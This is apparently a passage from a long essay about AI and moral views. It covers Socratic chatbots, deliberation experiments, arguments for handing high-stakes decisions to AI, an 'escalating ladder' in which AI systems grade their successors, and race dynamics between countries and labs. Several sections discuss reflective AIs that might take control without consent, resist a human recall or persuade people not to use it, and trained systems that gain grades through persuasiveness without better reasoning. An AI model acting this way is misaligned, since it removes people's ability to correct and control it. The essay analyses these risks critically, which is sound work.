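One way to limit AI's influence is to have it ask questions. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, starts from a dilemma. Life is becoming so complicated that people who refuse AI's help may be unable to act effectively, but those who accept it may lose control of their own priorities, because whoever designs the system decides how it frames their choices. Koralus calls this "autocomplete for life".

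Koralus compares such systems to "nudges", which change what people do without removing any of their options. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out will get more members than one who asks them to opt in. A single nudge may do little harm, but Koralus fears that if AI systems frame most choices for most people, people will stop learning from their own separate attempts, which is how societies find and correct mistakes. Koralus therefore wants AI to work more like Socrates, by asking questions that help people examine their own reasons. Instead of telling the officials that programs cannot suffer, it might ask what evidence would change their minds, or whether they would accept the same argument about an octopus.

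*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the best trial of this idea. In it, 1,173 Americans discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their views. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third set watched an unrelated video. The groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, as scored by a language model on qualities such as justification and respect. About 62% of them scored above the median video group. Writing without AI did not detectably improve the discussions, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme than the video did.

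The chatbot's questions did not seem to steer people, since all three sets had changed their opinions by about the same amount and in the same directions by the end. But the chatbot did not preserve variety. During the discussions, the distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in groups that had used the chatbot, 0.45 in those that had written alone and 0.37 in those that had watched the video. The chatbot improved discussions in groups whose members disagreed at the start but made little difference where everyone was already on the same side, which suggests that its questions cannot replace people who think differently.

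There is some evidence that questions also improve reasoning. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people spotted flawed statements more accurately when AI framed its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. But a chatbot can steer people by choosing which questions to ask, as Dai feared an AI might do through the comparisons it used to describe deletion. Nobody seems to have tested whether months of Socratic questioning would leave a population's moral views more varied than months of direct answers.

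Questions also take time. Users of *Critical Inker* (2026), a writing tool with a Socratic chatbot, liked being left to think but felt it sometimes asked things they had already answered. The officials could spare seven minutes before a ruling that might last for decades, but someone who wants to know how to word an email has no use for a dialogue. Developers could keep most of the convenience by having the AI ask questions only about disputed matters of value, which make up a small share of what people ask.

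### Rival arguments and first drafts

Chatbots could instead show people the case against their own view. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Fifty-nine percent of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot presented both sides and 33% of those whose chatbot agreed. Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant.

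An opposing chatbot tests people's views harder than a balanced one, but it does not necessarily keep those views varied. If everyone used one, each side would lose many of its members to the other side or to the middle. A balanced chatbot changes fewer minds and is probably safer as a default. But an official about to sign an irreversible law should want to hear from an opposing one.

Rival views may do more good when they come from other people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) let 711 people discuss politics online and move freely between groups. Those who received AI-suggested messages that took account of what others in the group thought became less likely to sort themselves into groups that agreed with them. Suggestions based only on the user's own view had no such effect, nor did telling people to write more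 considerately without AI's help. The effect did not require people to change their opinions, so this approach could preserve disagreement while making it easier to live with.

Several experiments suggest that forming one's own view before asking AI, another common suggestion, offers limited protection. Teng's participants rated every case before the chatbot tried to change their minds, and Lyu's had judged all 20 dilemmas alone a week earlier. Röttger's writers had already written their own paragraph, yet they preferred the AI's version 63% of the time. They edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, and warnings about its distortions made no reliable difference.

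These experiments don't show that forming a view first is useless, because they had no comparison group that skipped this step. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested whether doing a task alone first protects people from biased advice, but the task was classifying images for a simulated medical diagnosis, which has right answers that moral questions lack. Writing a first draft is still worth the few minutes it takes, because it leaves a record. An official who wrote last month that programs might suffer, and no longer thinks so, can at least ask what changed their mind.

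### Independent schools and traditions

If individuals can't protect their views alone, universities, religions and other communities might help by teaching their own ways of reasoning about ethics, with teachers and texts that don't depend on the same AI systems. Minority traditions have sometimes been right long before the majority. Quakers in Philadelphia banned their members from owning slaves in 1776, 89 years before the United States abolished slavery.

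No experiment has tested whether such institutions would keep moral views varied while most people use AI, and a proper test might take a generation. There is evidence that people can come to depend less on one another for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot became nearly as willing to take such matters to AI as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used a neutral chatbot. The main reason was that the flattering chatbot made them feel understood, not more certain of their views. To remain a source of independent judgment, a school may therefore need to make people feel understood as well as be rigorous.

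A school that stays independent by avoiding AI will work more slowly and may miss good arguments that everyone else has heard. Its members can also confirm one another's mistakes, and some traditions teach things that most outsiders consider cruel. It would probably be enough for such schools to keep AI out while students first work through a question, then let them compare their conclusions with AI's.

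### When agreement is progress

The most serious objection to all these protections is that moral views sometimes ought to converge. Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, and nobody should want to restore the range of opinion that existed in 1700. People also converge when they reason together without AI. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), opinions became less spread out on 40 of 44 questions after people deliberated in groups. The variance fell by more than 10% on 20 questions, compared with 6 questions in a control group.

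AI might bring more of this progress. Hewitt and colleagues found that chatbots tended to shift average opinion in the same directions as earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens studied an issue, questioned experts and debated one another. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a right answer. If AI reasons about ethics better than most people do, keeping it from influencing their views will mostly preserve their mistakes.

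But the experiments also show that a chatbot doesn't have to be right to be persuasive. Lyu and colleagues got similar results from chatbots with rival principles. Teng's chatbot made people stricter about some cases and more lenient about others, following a rule that ignored which judgment was better. When people agree after using systems like these, their agreement reflects the designers' instructions. Human teachers can be just as persuasive in a bad cause, but none has had an audience as large as ChatGPT's, which had reached 900 million people a week by February 2026.

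Agreement is better evidence of progress if people reached it through different advisers and after hearing the strongest case against it. The protections are meant to preserve those conditions. They don't have to stop a majority from acting. If AI correctly concludes that programs can suffer and a few schools still deny it, parliament can protect the programs anyway, since a law doesn't need unanimous support. But if everyone has come to agree with AI on something it got wrong, there may be nobody left to reopen the question.

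Variety in moral views does more harm when dissenters have power over the victims. If a parliament let one region go on treating programs as property out of respect for its traditions, the programs there might keep suffering for as long as the debate lasted. The parliament could instead let the region's schools teach that programs feel nothing, but forbid its companies to act on that belief.

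## Handing decisions to AI while keeping the power to take them back

The safeguards described so far mostly leave people in charge of the final decision. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that this is the wrong aim, because people who keep their options open will also keep their mistakes. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under this pen name while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. He favours a handoff, meaning a transfer of high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans can take them back. He would hand decisions only to systems that think carefully about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result.

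### The case for handoff

Adelstein's argument starts from the claim that people could easily miss most of the future's value. On the total view, the best population is the one with the highest total welfare. On critical-level views, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level. Compare a future with 10,000 lives at a welfare of 2 each and one with 10 lives at 20 each. On the total view, the larger population is worth 20,000 and the smaller one 200. But if the critical level is 5, each life in the larger population counts as −3, so that future is worth −30,000, while the smaller one is worth 150. A society that acts on the wrong theory could therefore get 1% of the available value, or do worse than if it had created nobody.

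Bentham's Bulldog doubts that good advice would be enough to save people from such mistakes. People who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he expects most people to shrug if a superintelligent AI tells them that the suffering of wild animals matters a great deal. He adds that people have already made the moral changes they minded least, so the AI's most important remaining advice will tend to be the advice they most dislike. In the digital-minds case, an AI that correctly concluded that programs suffer would be telling the government to close or transform a huge industry.

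He thinks AI could decide better for three reasons. Developers can deliberately aim to make AI virtuous, whereas evolution had no such aim. AI could also become far more intelligent than people, and it could decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He suspects he would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office.

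In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, though he doesn't say when. He rates current models' philosophical answers below those of PhD students and professional philosophers but above those of most undergraduates. He expects later models to become at least somewhat better than the best human philosophers. He thinks such models would probably still miss most of the future's value but would be closer to the truth than people are.

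The case for handing decisions to AI depends heavily on how bad the alternative is. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world that nobody steers by any moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise between reasonable views. He also guesses that, if there are moral facts, the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, so the unguided world would have less than 1% of the best world's value. On these numbers, a handoff with a 5% chance of the best world and a 95% chance of a worthless one would be at least five times as good as leaving people in charge. But if the handoff also carried a 5% chance of a world as bad as the best one is good, this advantage would disappear.

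Human prospects may also be better than Bentham's Bulldog assumes. MacAskill estimated that a future in which humanity survives would achieve 5 to 10% of the possible value, though his estimate includes futures in which AI makes the decisions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that hardly anyone aims for the morally best future. That is true today, but the long reflection and viatopia are attempts to change it.

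### Conditions for letting go

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power to AI yet. He first wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and a record of good decisions in smaller jobs, such as running a company. Then, for a period, people should make the high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. The systems should have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and no wish to lock in their current values. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they will make and good at philosophy, which he would check with benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best humans.

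AI may become good at coding, mathematics and science before it becomes wise. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether this lag is inevitable. If it happens, AI systems will look ready on every measure that people can easily check before they have the wisdom that is harder to check. In the comments on the essay at Forethought, one reader challenged its author to name the most recently discovered moral truth and the evidence for it. Another doubted that something with no body and no fear of extinction could be trusted to value life. The author replied that his claim is conditional, and that people should hand over decisions only if they have guarantees.

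The handoff could happen through politics. Bentham's Bulldog expects digital minds to become so numerous that, if they had political rights, they would eventually make nearly all decisions. Preventing this would mean denying a say to most of the beings affected. His argument takes a side on the question the digital-minds officials are trying to answer, though he thinks even a low probability of digital experience is enough given such large numbers. On a Forethought podcast, Goldstein and Salib preferred giving the vote to AI systems with their own values over deferring to AI wholesale. This would at least make the systems argue with people and with one another. But one of the essay's readers doubted that people would notice much difference between a single enlightened AI ruler and an electorate that was 99% digital.

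### The escalating ladder

To hand over safely, people need AI that is good at philosophy and some way of knowing that it is. Apart from Shulman's plan to train systems on different epistemic constitutions, Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on them. They grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion.
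2. Developers modify the systems to earn better grades, until the systems are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which developers improve in the same way.
4. Each generation then grades its successor, for as long as graders can judge work better than their own.

The first step, handing decisions to AI, depends on philosophers being willing to take it. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros argue that the profession should help build AI tools for philosophy as well as use them.

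The ladder's premise is that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, whose work people can recognise as very good even if they could never match it. The history of logical positivism also supports the premise. Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or if experience could test it. Students quickly see the problem when someone asks how experience could test the positivists' own claim, though few of them would have thought to ask.

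Noticing what nobody has pointed out is much harder. A philosopher who grades an AI's argument about digital minds has to judge whether it answers the best objection. If the philosopher has never thought of that objection, the argument will look complete.

Recognising skill is also different from recognising truth, since philosophers can admire Parfit and still reject his conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian, who bases ethics on duties that reason imposes, might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. The ladder would then produce ever more skilful defenders of both theories. He replies that anyone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and that people competent enough in philosophy may likewise see which moral theories are true. The comparison is weak because biologists could check their theory against fossils, while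 philosophers who have spent their lives on population ethics still disagree about it.

Training makes the grading less reliable. Developers reward whatever earns high grades, so a system can improve its grades by becoming more persuasive without reasoning any better. The graders' biases can also pass from one generation of systems to the next. If the first philosophers slightly favour the view that nothing made of silicon can feel, the systems they grade highly will tend to share that view, and will then favour it when they grade their successors. Even a small chance of an undetected bias at each step adds up over many generations. In an interview with Adelstein for Forethought, Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

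Researchers could test the premise on people by asking undergraduates to rank anonymous essays by other undergraduates, doctoral students and professors, and comparing their rankings with those of experts. If the undergraduates could tell a doctoral student's essay from an undergraduate's but not from a professor's, each step of the ladder would have to be short.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests building ladders with several different models and trusting the answers they agree on, but models that share errors may agree for bad reasons. A stricter test would have Kantians grade the first generation of one ladder and utilitarians the first generation of another. If both ladders led to the same view, at least one would have moved away from the opinions of its original graders. If each ladder instead led back to its graders' own theory, we would have better arguments but still not know which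 theory is right.

### Conclusions that look strange

Philosophers who grade only the reasoning behind an answer must still decide how to treat absurd conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog would let them count a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, as evidence of bad reasoning, but he also expects the correct moral view to look "bizarre and alien". The Forethought interview covered the risk that people who select against "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre.

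For example, an early system might argue that deleting certain programs is worse than killing a dog. Its graders find this ridiculous and give it a low score, so developers train the system to stop doing this. The next generation never makes the argument, and neither do the systems it grades. Several generations later, officials find that every system considers deletion harmless, and they take this agreement as evidence that it is.

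Graders who accepted every strange conclusion would have no protection against a system that had gone badly wrong, so they need to be able to reject some. They could reduce the danger of rejecting a correct one by keeping rejected conclusions on file, along with the arguments for them, and having later graders judge them without knowing the earlier verdict. A rejection would then only postpone the decision, which does little harm as long as someone eventually reviews the file.

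Some people might not want to follow a correct morality that seemed alien to them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that they could keep the solar system for ordinary human purposes and let AI decide what to do with the rest of space. He adds that human values will change beyond recognition anyway, unless someone locks them in. In the Forethought interview, he leaned towards telling AI to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expected the two to coincide.

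### Three ways to share decisions

The harm from an AI's philosophical mistake depends on who can overrule it. In an irreversible handoff, people give up that power for good. The interview calls this tying ourselves to the mast, after Odysseus, who ordered his crew to bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In a reversible handoff, people can take decisions back through a legal process. Bentham's Bulldog compares this process to a constitutional convention and recommends it if the handoff comes early. In a third arrangement, AI makes routine decisions and people make the hard ones.

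| Arrangement | AI is right and people reject its answer | AI is wrong and people accept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible handoff | The right answer stands against people's wishes | The mistake lasts unless the AI corrects itself |
| Reversible handoff | People can take power back and undo the right answer | The mistake lasts until people change their minds and act |
| Hard choices kept for people | People's mistake stands wherever they kept the decision | People approve the mistake, or never see it if the AI called the case easy |

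An irreversible handoff to AI would do the most good where people are wrong and refuse to change their minds. For example, it could protect digital minds even if every voter wanted to exploit them. Bentham's Bulldog denies that such a handoff is obviously riskier than leaving power with humans, who have kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. But humans who keep power now can still hand it over later, whereas an AI might never give it back. Keeping humans in charge for now therefore preserves more options, as long as no human group makes its own rule permanent first.

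An irreversible handoff could also give power to whoever controls the AI. A reader at Forethought objected that states and companies can rewrite an AI's mind in a way nobody can rewrite a person's. Bentham's Bulldog answered that a system they controlled would presumably not be virtuous, so it would not qualify. The reader replied that they could build a virtuous system, wait for the public to trust it with power, and then change it. As one remedy, the essay proposes handing over power only if the leading companies' models all agree on the plan. That helps against a single dishonest company, but less against mistakes the models share.

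### When a veto helps

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how well people can tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Take a yes-or-no question that the AI gets right with probability a. People overturn a wrong answer with probability d and a right one with probability f. The power to overturn answers makes the final answer more likely to be right if

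d · (1 − a) > f · a

With illustrative values of d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the veto raises accuracy from 80% to 82% for one AI but lowers it from 95% to 88% for a more accurate one. The veto reduces accuracy once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time.

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But people who wrongly overturn a right answer can restore it later, while an irreversible handoff could make a wrong answer permanent. If wrongly overturning an answer does only a tenth as much harm as the other mistake, the veto remains useful until the AI is right about 98% of the time. But even a temporary mistake harms any programs that suffer before it is corrected.

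Neither column of the table shows an immediate benefit from a reversible handoff. Being able to reverse the decision helps when the AI is wrong and people realize it, so this depends on people whose views do not all come from the AI.

### Keeping the hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a different reason for keeping some decisions with people. In her draft paper *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she argues that AI designers wrongly assume one option must always be better than, worse than, or just as good as another. Two options can also be "on a par". For example, someone might think neither of two careers is better, and still think so after the pay in one rises slightly. If the careers had been equally good, the extra pay would have made that one better. More information may not help, because the difficulty can lie in the options rather than in what the person knows about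 them.

In Chang's example, a hiring committee uses an AI to compare two leading candidates. Arun is very productive, while Bing is creative and a better colleague. The AI reports that the choice is hard instead of picking one. The committee discusses it and commits to productivity, so the AI gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun first and uses the new weight for later applicants. If the committee chose Arun without committing to productivity, the AI would record the choice but keep treating such cases as hard.

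An accurate prediction of the committee's choice could not replace the choice itself because, in Chang's view, committing to an option can give it value it did not have before, and predicting the commitment can't. If the committee only pretended to commit, the AI would start ranking slightly more productive applicants first even though, by the committee's real values, the choice was still hard. Chang's view conflicts with the plan to let AI work out what humans would want on reflection. If Chang is right, an AI could perfectly predict the result of a long reflection and still be wrong to act on it, because nobody had yet made the commitments.

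In a true hard case, neither option is better until someone commits to it, so the AI cannot be right while the people are wrong. Whether programs can suffer is probably not a hard case, because the question seems to have an answer that people don't know. A machine that followed Chang's scheme strictly might therefore settle it without asking anyone. A better candidate for a hard case is how to weigh a small risk that programs suffer against a faster cure for a disease.

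A broader rule would catch both questions. In Chicago Booth Review's *Do We Trust A.I. to Make the Right Decisions?*, the researcher Berkeley Dietvorst advises organisations to consider giving a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact. Bentham's Bulldog would object that this leaves more room for human error. Both rules also need someone to sort the cases. If an AI does the sorting and wrongly treats a moral question as routine, the officials will never hear of it, so they would have to check a random sample of the cases it classified as routine.

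### How a right of recall can lapse

People may be unable to take decisions back from AI even if the law lets them. One reader at Forethought posted a critique of the case for handoff that they had asked an AI to write. The critique called reversibility "illusory" once AI systems are vastly more intelligent than people and control infrastructure. Nobody has observed a handoff on this scale, so the claim is untested, but it is easy to see how people could lose the ability to reverse one.

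People may lose the skill to judge when to take a decision back. If officials stop making difficult rulings for 30 years, their successors will have nobody to learn from. In the veto example, they would become less likely to overturn wrong answers and more likely to overturn correct ones. Once they could no longer tell the two apart, the veto would improve the outcome only if the AI was wrong more than half the time. A right of recall used by unskilled people could therefore do more harm than having no such right.

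The more a government depends on AI, the harder it is to take decisions back. Once AI systems run the courts, the electricity grid and the pension system, a government that wants to reverse one philosophical ruling may have to replace the systems that carry it out. This gets harder each year, even if the AI never resists. If there were a 3% chance each year that taking decisions back became impractical, the government would have about a 54% chance of still being able to do it after 20 years and a 22% chance after 50.

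People could keep the right to take decisions back from an AI but be persuaded not to use it. Voters who are considering a recall will probably ask an AI about it, and chatbots can already shift people's moral judgments in ways that last for weeks. Even an honest AI will advise against overturning its rulings if it believes they are correct, and it may have better arguments than anyone on the other side.

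A reversible handoff also requires an unusual AI, one that cares enough about doing right to deserve power but will still step down when it expects people to use that power terribly. One of the essay's readers asked whether reflective systems would have a reason to take control without consent if they discovered that human values were wrong. A corrigible system would step down, but Bentham's Bulldog wants systems that pursue what is good, and these might see a recall as a catastrophe they had a duty to prevent. Developers would have to train them to value human control for its own sake, or to doubt their own judgment most when they conclude that they should keep power.

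People can keep their skills by continuing to practise. A panel could decide a sample of cases without AI's help, before seeing the AI's rulings. If the panel's decisions had no legal force, this would take only its members' time, and comparing their decisions with the AI's would show where people and AI disagree. Giving the panel's decisions legal force would give its members better practice but would lead to more mistakes. If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, letting people make 5% of the decisions lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

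The government could also hand over one area at a time, keep other systems able to take over each area, and make every handoff expire unless people renew it, as Jefferson wanted for laws. The government should occasionally take back a minor decision while the AI is working well, since otherwise it would have little reason to believe it could take back a major one.

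## Competition and the price of restraint

A government that keeps people able to overrule its AI systems will often act more slowly than one that doesn't, and its rivals may benefit from the delay. Suppose two countries face the digital-minds question. Each would prefer that both study it before letting companies run billions of copies. But if one country studies the question while the other builds the industry immediately, the second gets richer and perhaps much stronger militarily. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with country A's first in each pair.

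| | B reflects | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A reflects | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B reflects, A gets 4 by rushing and only 3 by reflecting. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by reflecting. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each, which both prefer, if both had reflected. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

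Countries may hold back if they fear that rushing could ruin them both, for example because they lose control of their AI systems. Once the chance of ruin passes 25%, rushing alone is worth less than 3 on average, and each country will be content to reflect if it is confident that the other will too. The risk of a philosophical mistake gives a country much less reason to hold back. If it loses control of its AI, it suffers along with everyone else, but if it wrongly decides that programs feel nothing, it gets a cheap workforce. Competition may therefore prevent reflection on values even where it leaves some room for safety.

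### Repeated play and verification

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill applies the prisoner's dilemma to the United States and China during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. He is more hopeful than a single round of the game would suggest, because the two countries would play many rounds and each could respond to the other's earlier choices.

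Suppose the countries choose again every month, with a 90% chance that the rivalry continues for another month. It then lasts ten months on average, so countries that always reflect can expect 30 points each. Suppose also that once a country discovers its rival rushing, it rushes from then on. If A secretly rushes and B finds out within a month, A gets 4 points for that month and 1 for each of the nine more months it can expect, for a total of 13. A can expect more points from rushing than from reflecting only if it can hide the rushing for at least 11 months.

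MacAskill thinks hiding it would be very hard because the two countries can spy on each other so well. He also expects their leaders to want a slower pace, since they could lose their own positions if the economy doubled every six months. One country could start by pledging to limit how many power stations it builds each year, then keep that pledge and wait for the other to match it.

A short lead would undo this if it could decide the whole contest. Suppose one hidden month of rushing might let A win outright and then get 4 points a month, with B unable to respond. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 63%. If victory is worth 10 points a month, a 21% chance is enough. MacAskill sees this danger too, because at the peak of an intelligence explosion a country might leapfrog its competitor before anyone noticed. Slow inspections also let a cheat gain more as research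 speeds up. If inspectors take a month to spot a breach and research is running at ten times today's speed, the cheat gains ten months of progress at today's rate.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing work and disclose what share goes into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that the basic scheme could not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

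The parties also have to agree on what to limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and assist users. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is a useful measure but misses what later training adds. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives an example from Kaplan's data. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored lower on an index of capability, at 137 against 149.

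Counting computing power may miss some dangerous systems. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worried that clusters too small for inspectors to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous systems. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covers only most of the models and that the strongest may have used more.

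### What developers and states lose

A developer that holds a model back may lose customers to rivals that don't. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's prospectus warning investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

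Short delays may cost less than this suggests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and the company's shares rose about 7% that morning. However, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, and nobody outside the company can check the original schedule.

Restraint can also attract staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had persuaded them. Amodei has found that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" works for practices that recruits care about, and probably few recruits choose an employer by how open its models leave philosophical questions such as those in population ethics.

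States fear losing power. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to preserve American dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

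If a small lead would not let one country dominate the other, a country that falls a few months behind can recover, and both have a reason to wait because they will keep dealing with each other. MacAskill thinks that a lead during an intelligence explosion could plausibly be decisive, because superintelligent labour might soon make up over 99% of the economy. Nobody has seen such an explosion, so we can't yet settle the question with evidence. But leaders who believe that a small lead is decisive will rush even if they are wrong.

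### Who is left to decide

Careless people gain power if only careful people hold back. Suppose careful countries start with 90% of the world's resources and grow by 10% a year, while careless countries grow by 30% a year because they use digital workers without asking whether those workers suffer. The careless countries hold about 37% of the resources after ten years and about 76% after 20. They then make most of the decisions, even though nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect makes waiting less worthwhile, because whoever holds power at the end is less likely to use what people have learned in the meantime.

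Something similar can happen inside companies when worried researchers resign and leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". But evidently many worried people have stayed, since more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help slow automated AI development.

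The selection effect also gives careful people a reason to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing towards superintelligence to set a good example also pushes its competitors to race. Anyone who trusts their own judgment can make this argument for racing, and hardly any developer considers itself the careless one. The argument can justify staying in the race, but it gives no reason to believe that the winner will stop to reflect.

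### Ways to slow an intelligence explosion

MacAskill discusses three ways to slow an intelligence explosion. In the first, one country or coalition gets far enough ahead to stop or slow down at critical moments without being overtaken. The United States might manage this by investing heavily, protecting its models from theft, attracting Chinese researchers and restricting chip exports. It could then use its lead to proceed cautiously by keeping people involved in AI research. It could also choose not to pool its companies' computers, since pooling them would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power.

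Current leads would not give developers much time to slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei puts the leading American developers within a few months of one another, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leader that is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed will lose its lead after 24 months. Thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger, but even that lead might leave time for only the shortest versions of a deep reflection, not for centuries of debate.

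A country strong enough to wait safely is also strong enough to impose its values on everyone else, and nothing obliges it to use its lead to think. Building the lead also alarms rivals. MacAskill suggests that China might instead agree to let the United States go ahead alone, in return for a share of the benefits and guarantees of its sovereignty. He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. Both amount to 80% of a pie on average, so the offer appeals to people who value each extra slice less than the one before. A ruler who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with one ideal would not have that reason to accept. China would also need a way to enforce these promises after the United States had become far stronger.

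A multilateral project would end the race between its members. MacAskill accepts that one including China looks politically infeasible now, but notes that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners within a few years of fighting wars. But a successful project could become something like a world government. Its members would have to decide whom their AI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AI obeyed the board and did nearly all the world's work, the board would even decide whether to return power to governments. Hanson's objection to enforcing a long reflection also applies here.

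MacAskill prefers plans that divide power among companies in the leading country, among democracies in a coalition, or across a fully global project. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could demand a say because the chip industry depends on them. But each additional party with a veto slows the project, giving outsiders more time to catch up.

Governments could also pass rules that are worth having for other reasons and would slow AI down. Examples include safety tests for any AI that helps develop AI, environmental limits on power stations, and a requirement that people supervise robots, which would protect jobs. Physical limits are easier to check because inspectors can see a power station but not an improvement in software. A country that adopts such rules alone puts its companies at a disadvantage and rewards less responsible ones elsewhere, so MacAskill thinks the rules would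 probably need international agreement.

In one example that would directly affect the digital-minds officials, he suggests giving AI systems rights to good treatment and to payment for their work, which would make automated research more expensive. These rights might be justified anyway, because the systems might have moral status. But if officials granted them mainly to slow a race, they would be giving AI systems income and property before finding out whether the systems can feel anything. Protection from cruelty is safer to try first, because it would be easier to withdraw than property.

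### Which safeguards can survive competition

The strategies for keeping philosophical questions open differ greatly in how many parties have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who has to take part | What a holdout can do |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide pause or long reflection | Nearly everyone able to act | Make an irreversible choice for all |
| Limits on claiming space | Every power able to launch | Claim resources permanently |
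| Expiry clauses | The parties to a law or treaty | Gain strength before the renewal |
| Human power to overrule AI | One government | Act faster in a crisis |
| Several AI advisers | One government or company | Decide more cheaply |
| A less dogmatic model | One developer | Attract users who want firm answers |

Strategies that need fewer parties to cooperate also tend to protect fewer people. A worldwide pause, if it held, would protect everyone from a rash decision, while a developer that trains a less dogmatic model affects only its own users. But the developer can start immediately, and no one will have seized power if the attempt fails.

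Expiry clauses are a good compromise because they need not slow anyone down and legislators already use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a draft bill that would have stopped American states from regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years.

The disadvantage to a government of letting people overrule AI depends on how urgent the decision is. A country loses little by taking a year to decide the legal status of programs if nobody is running them in large numbers yet, but it could lose a war by delaying its response to a missile attack. Governments can therefore keep slow human judgment for questions of value even if they have to automate some urgent decisions, provided they settle the relevant values before an emergency.

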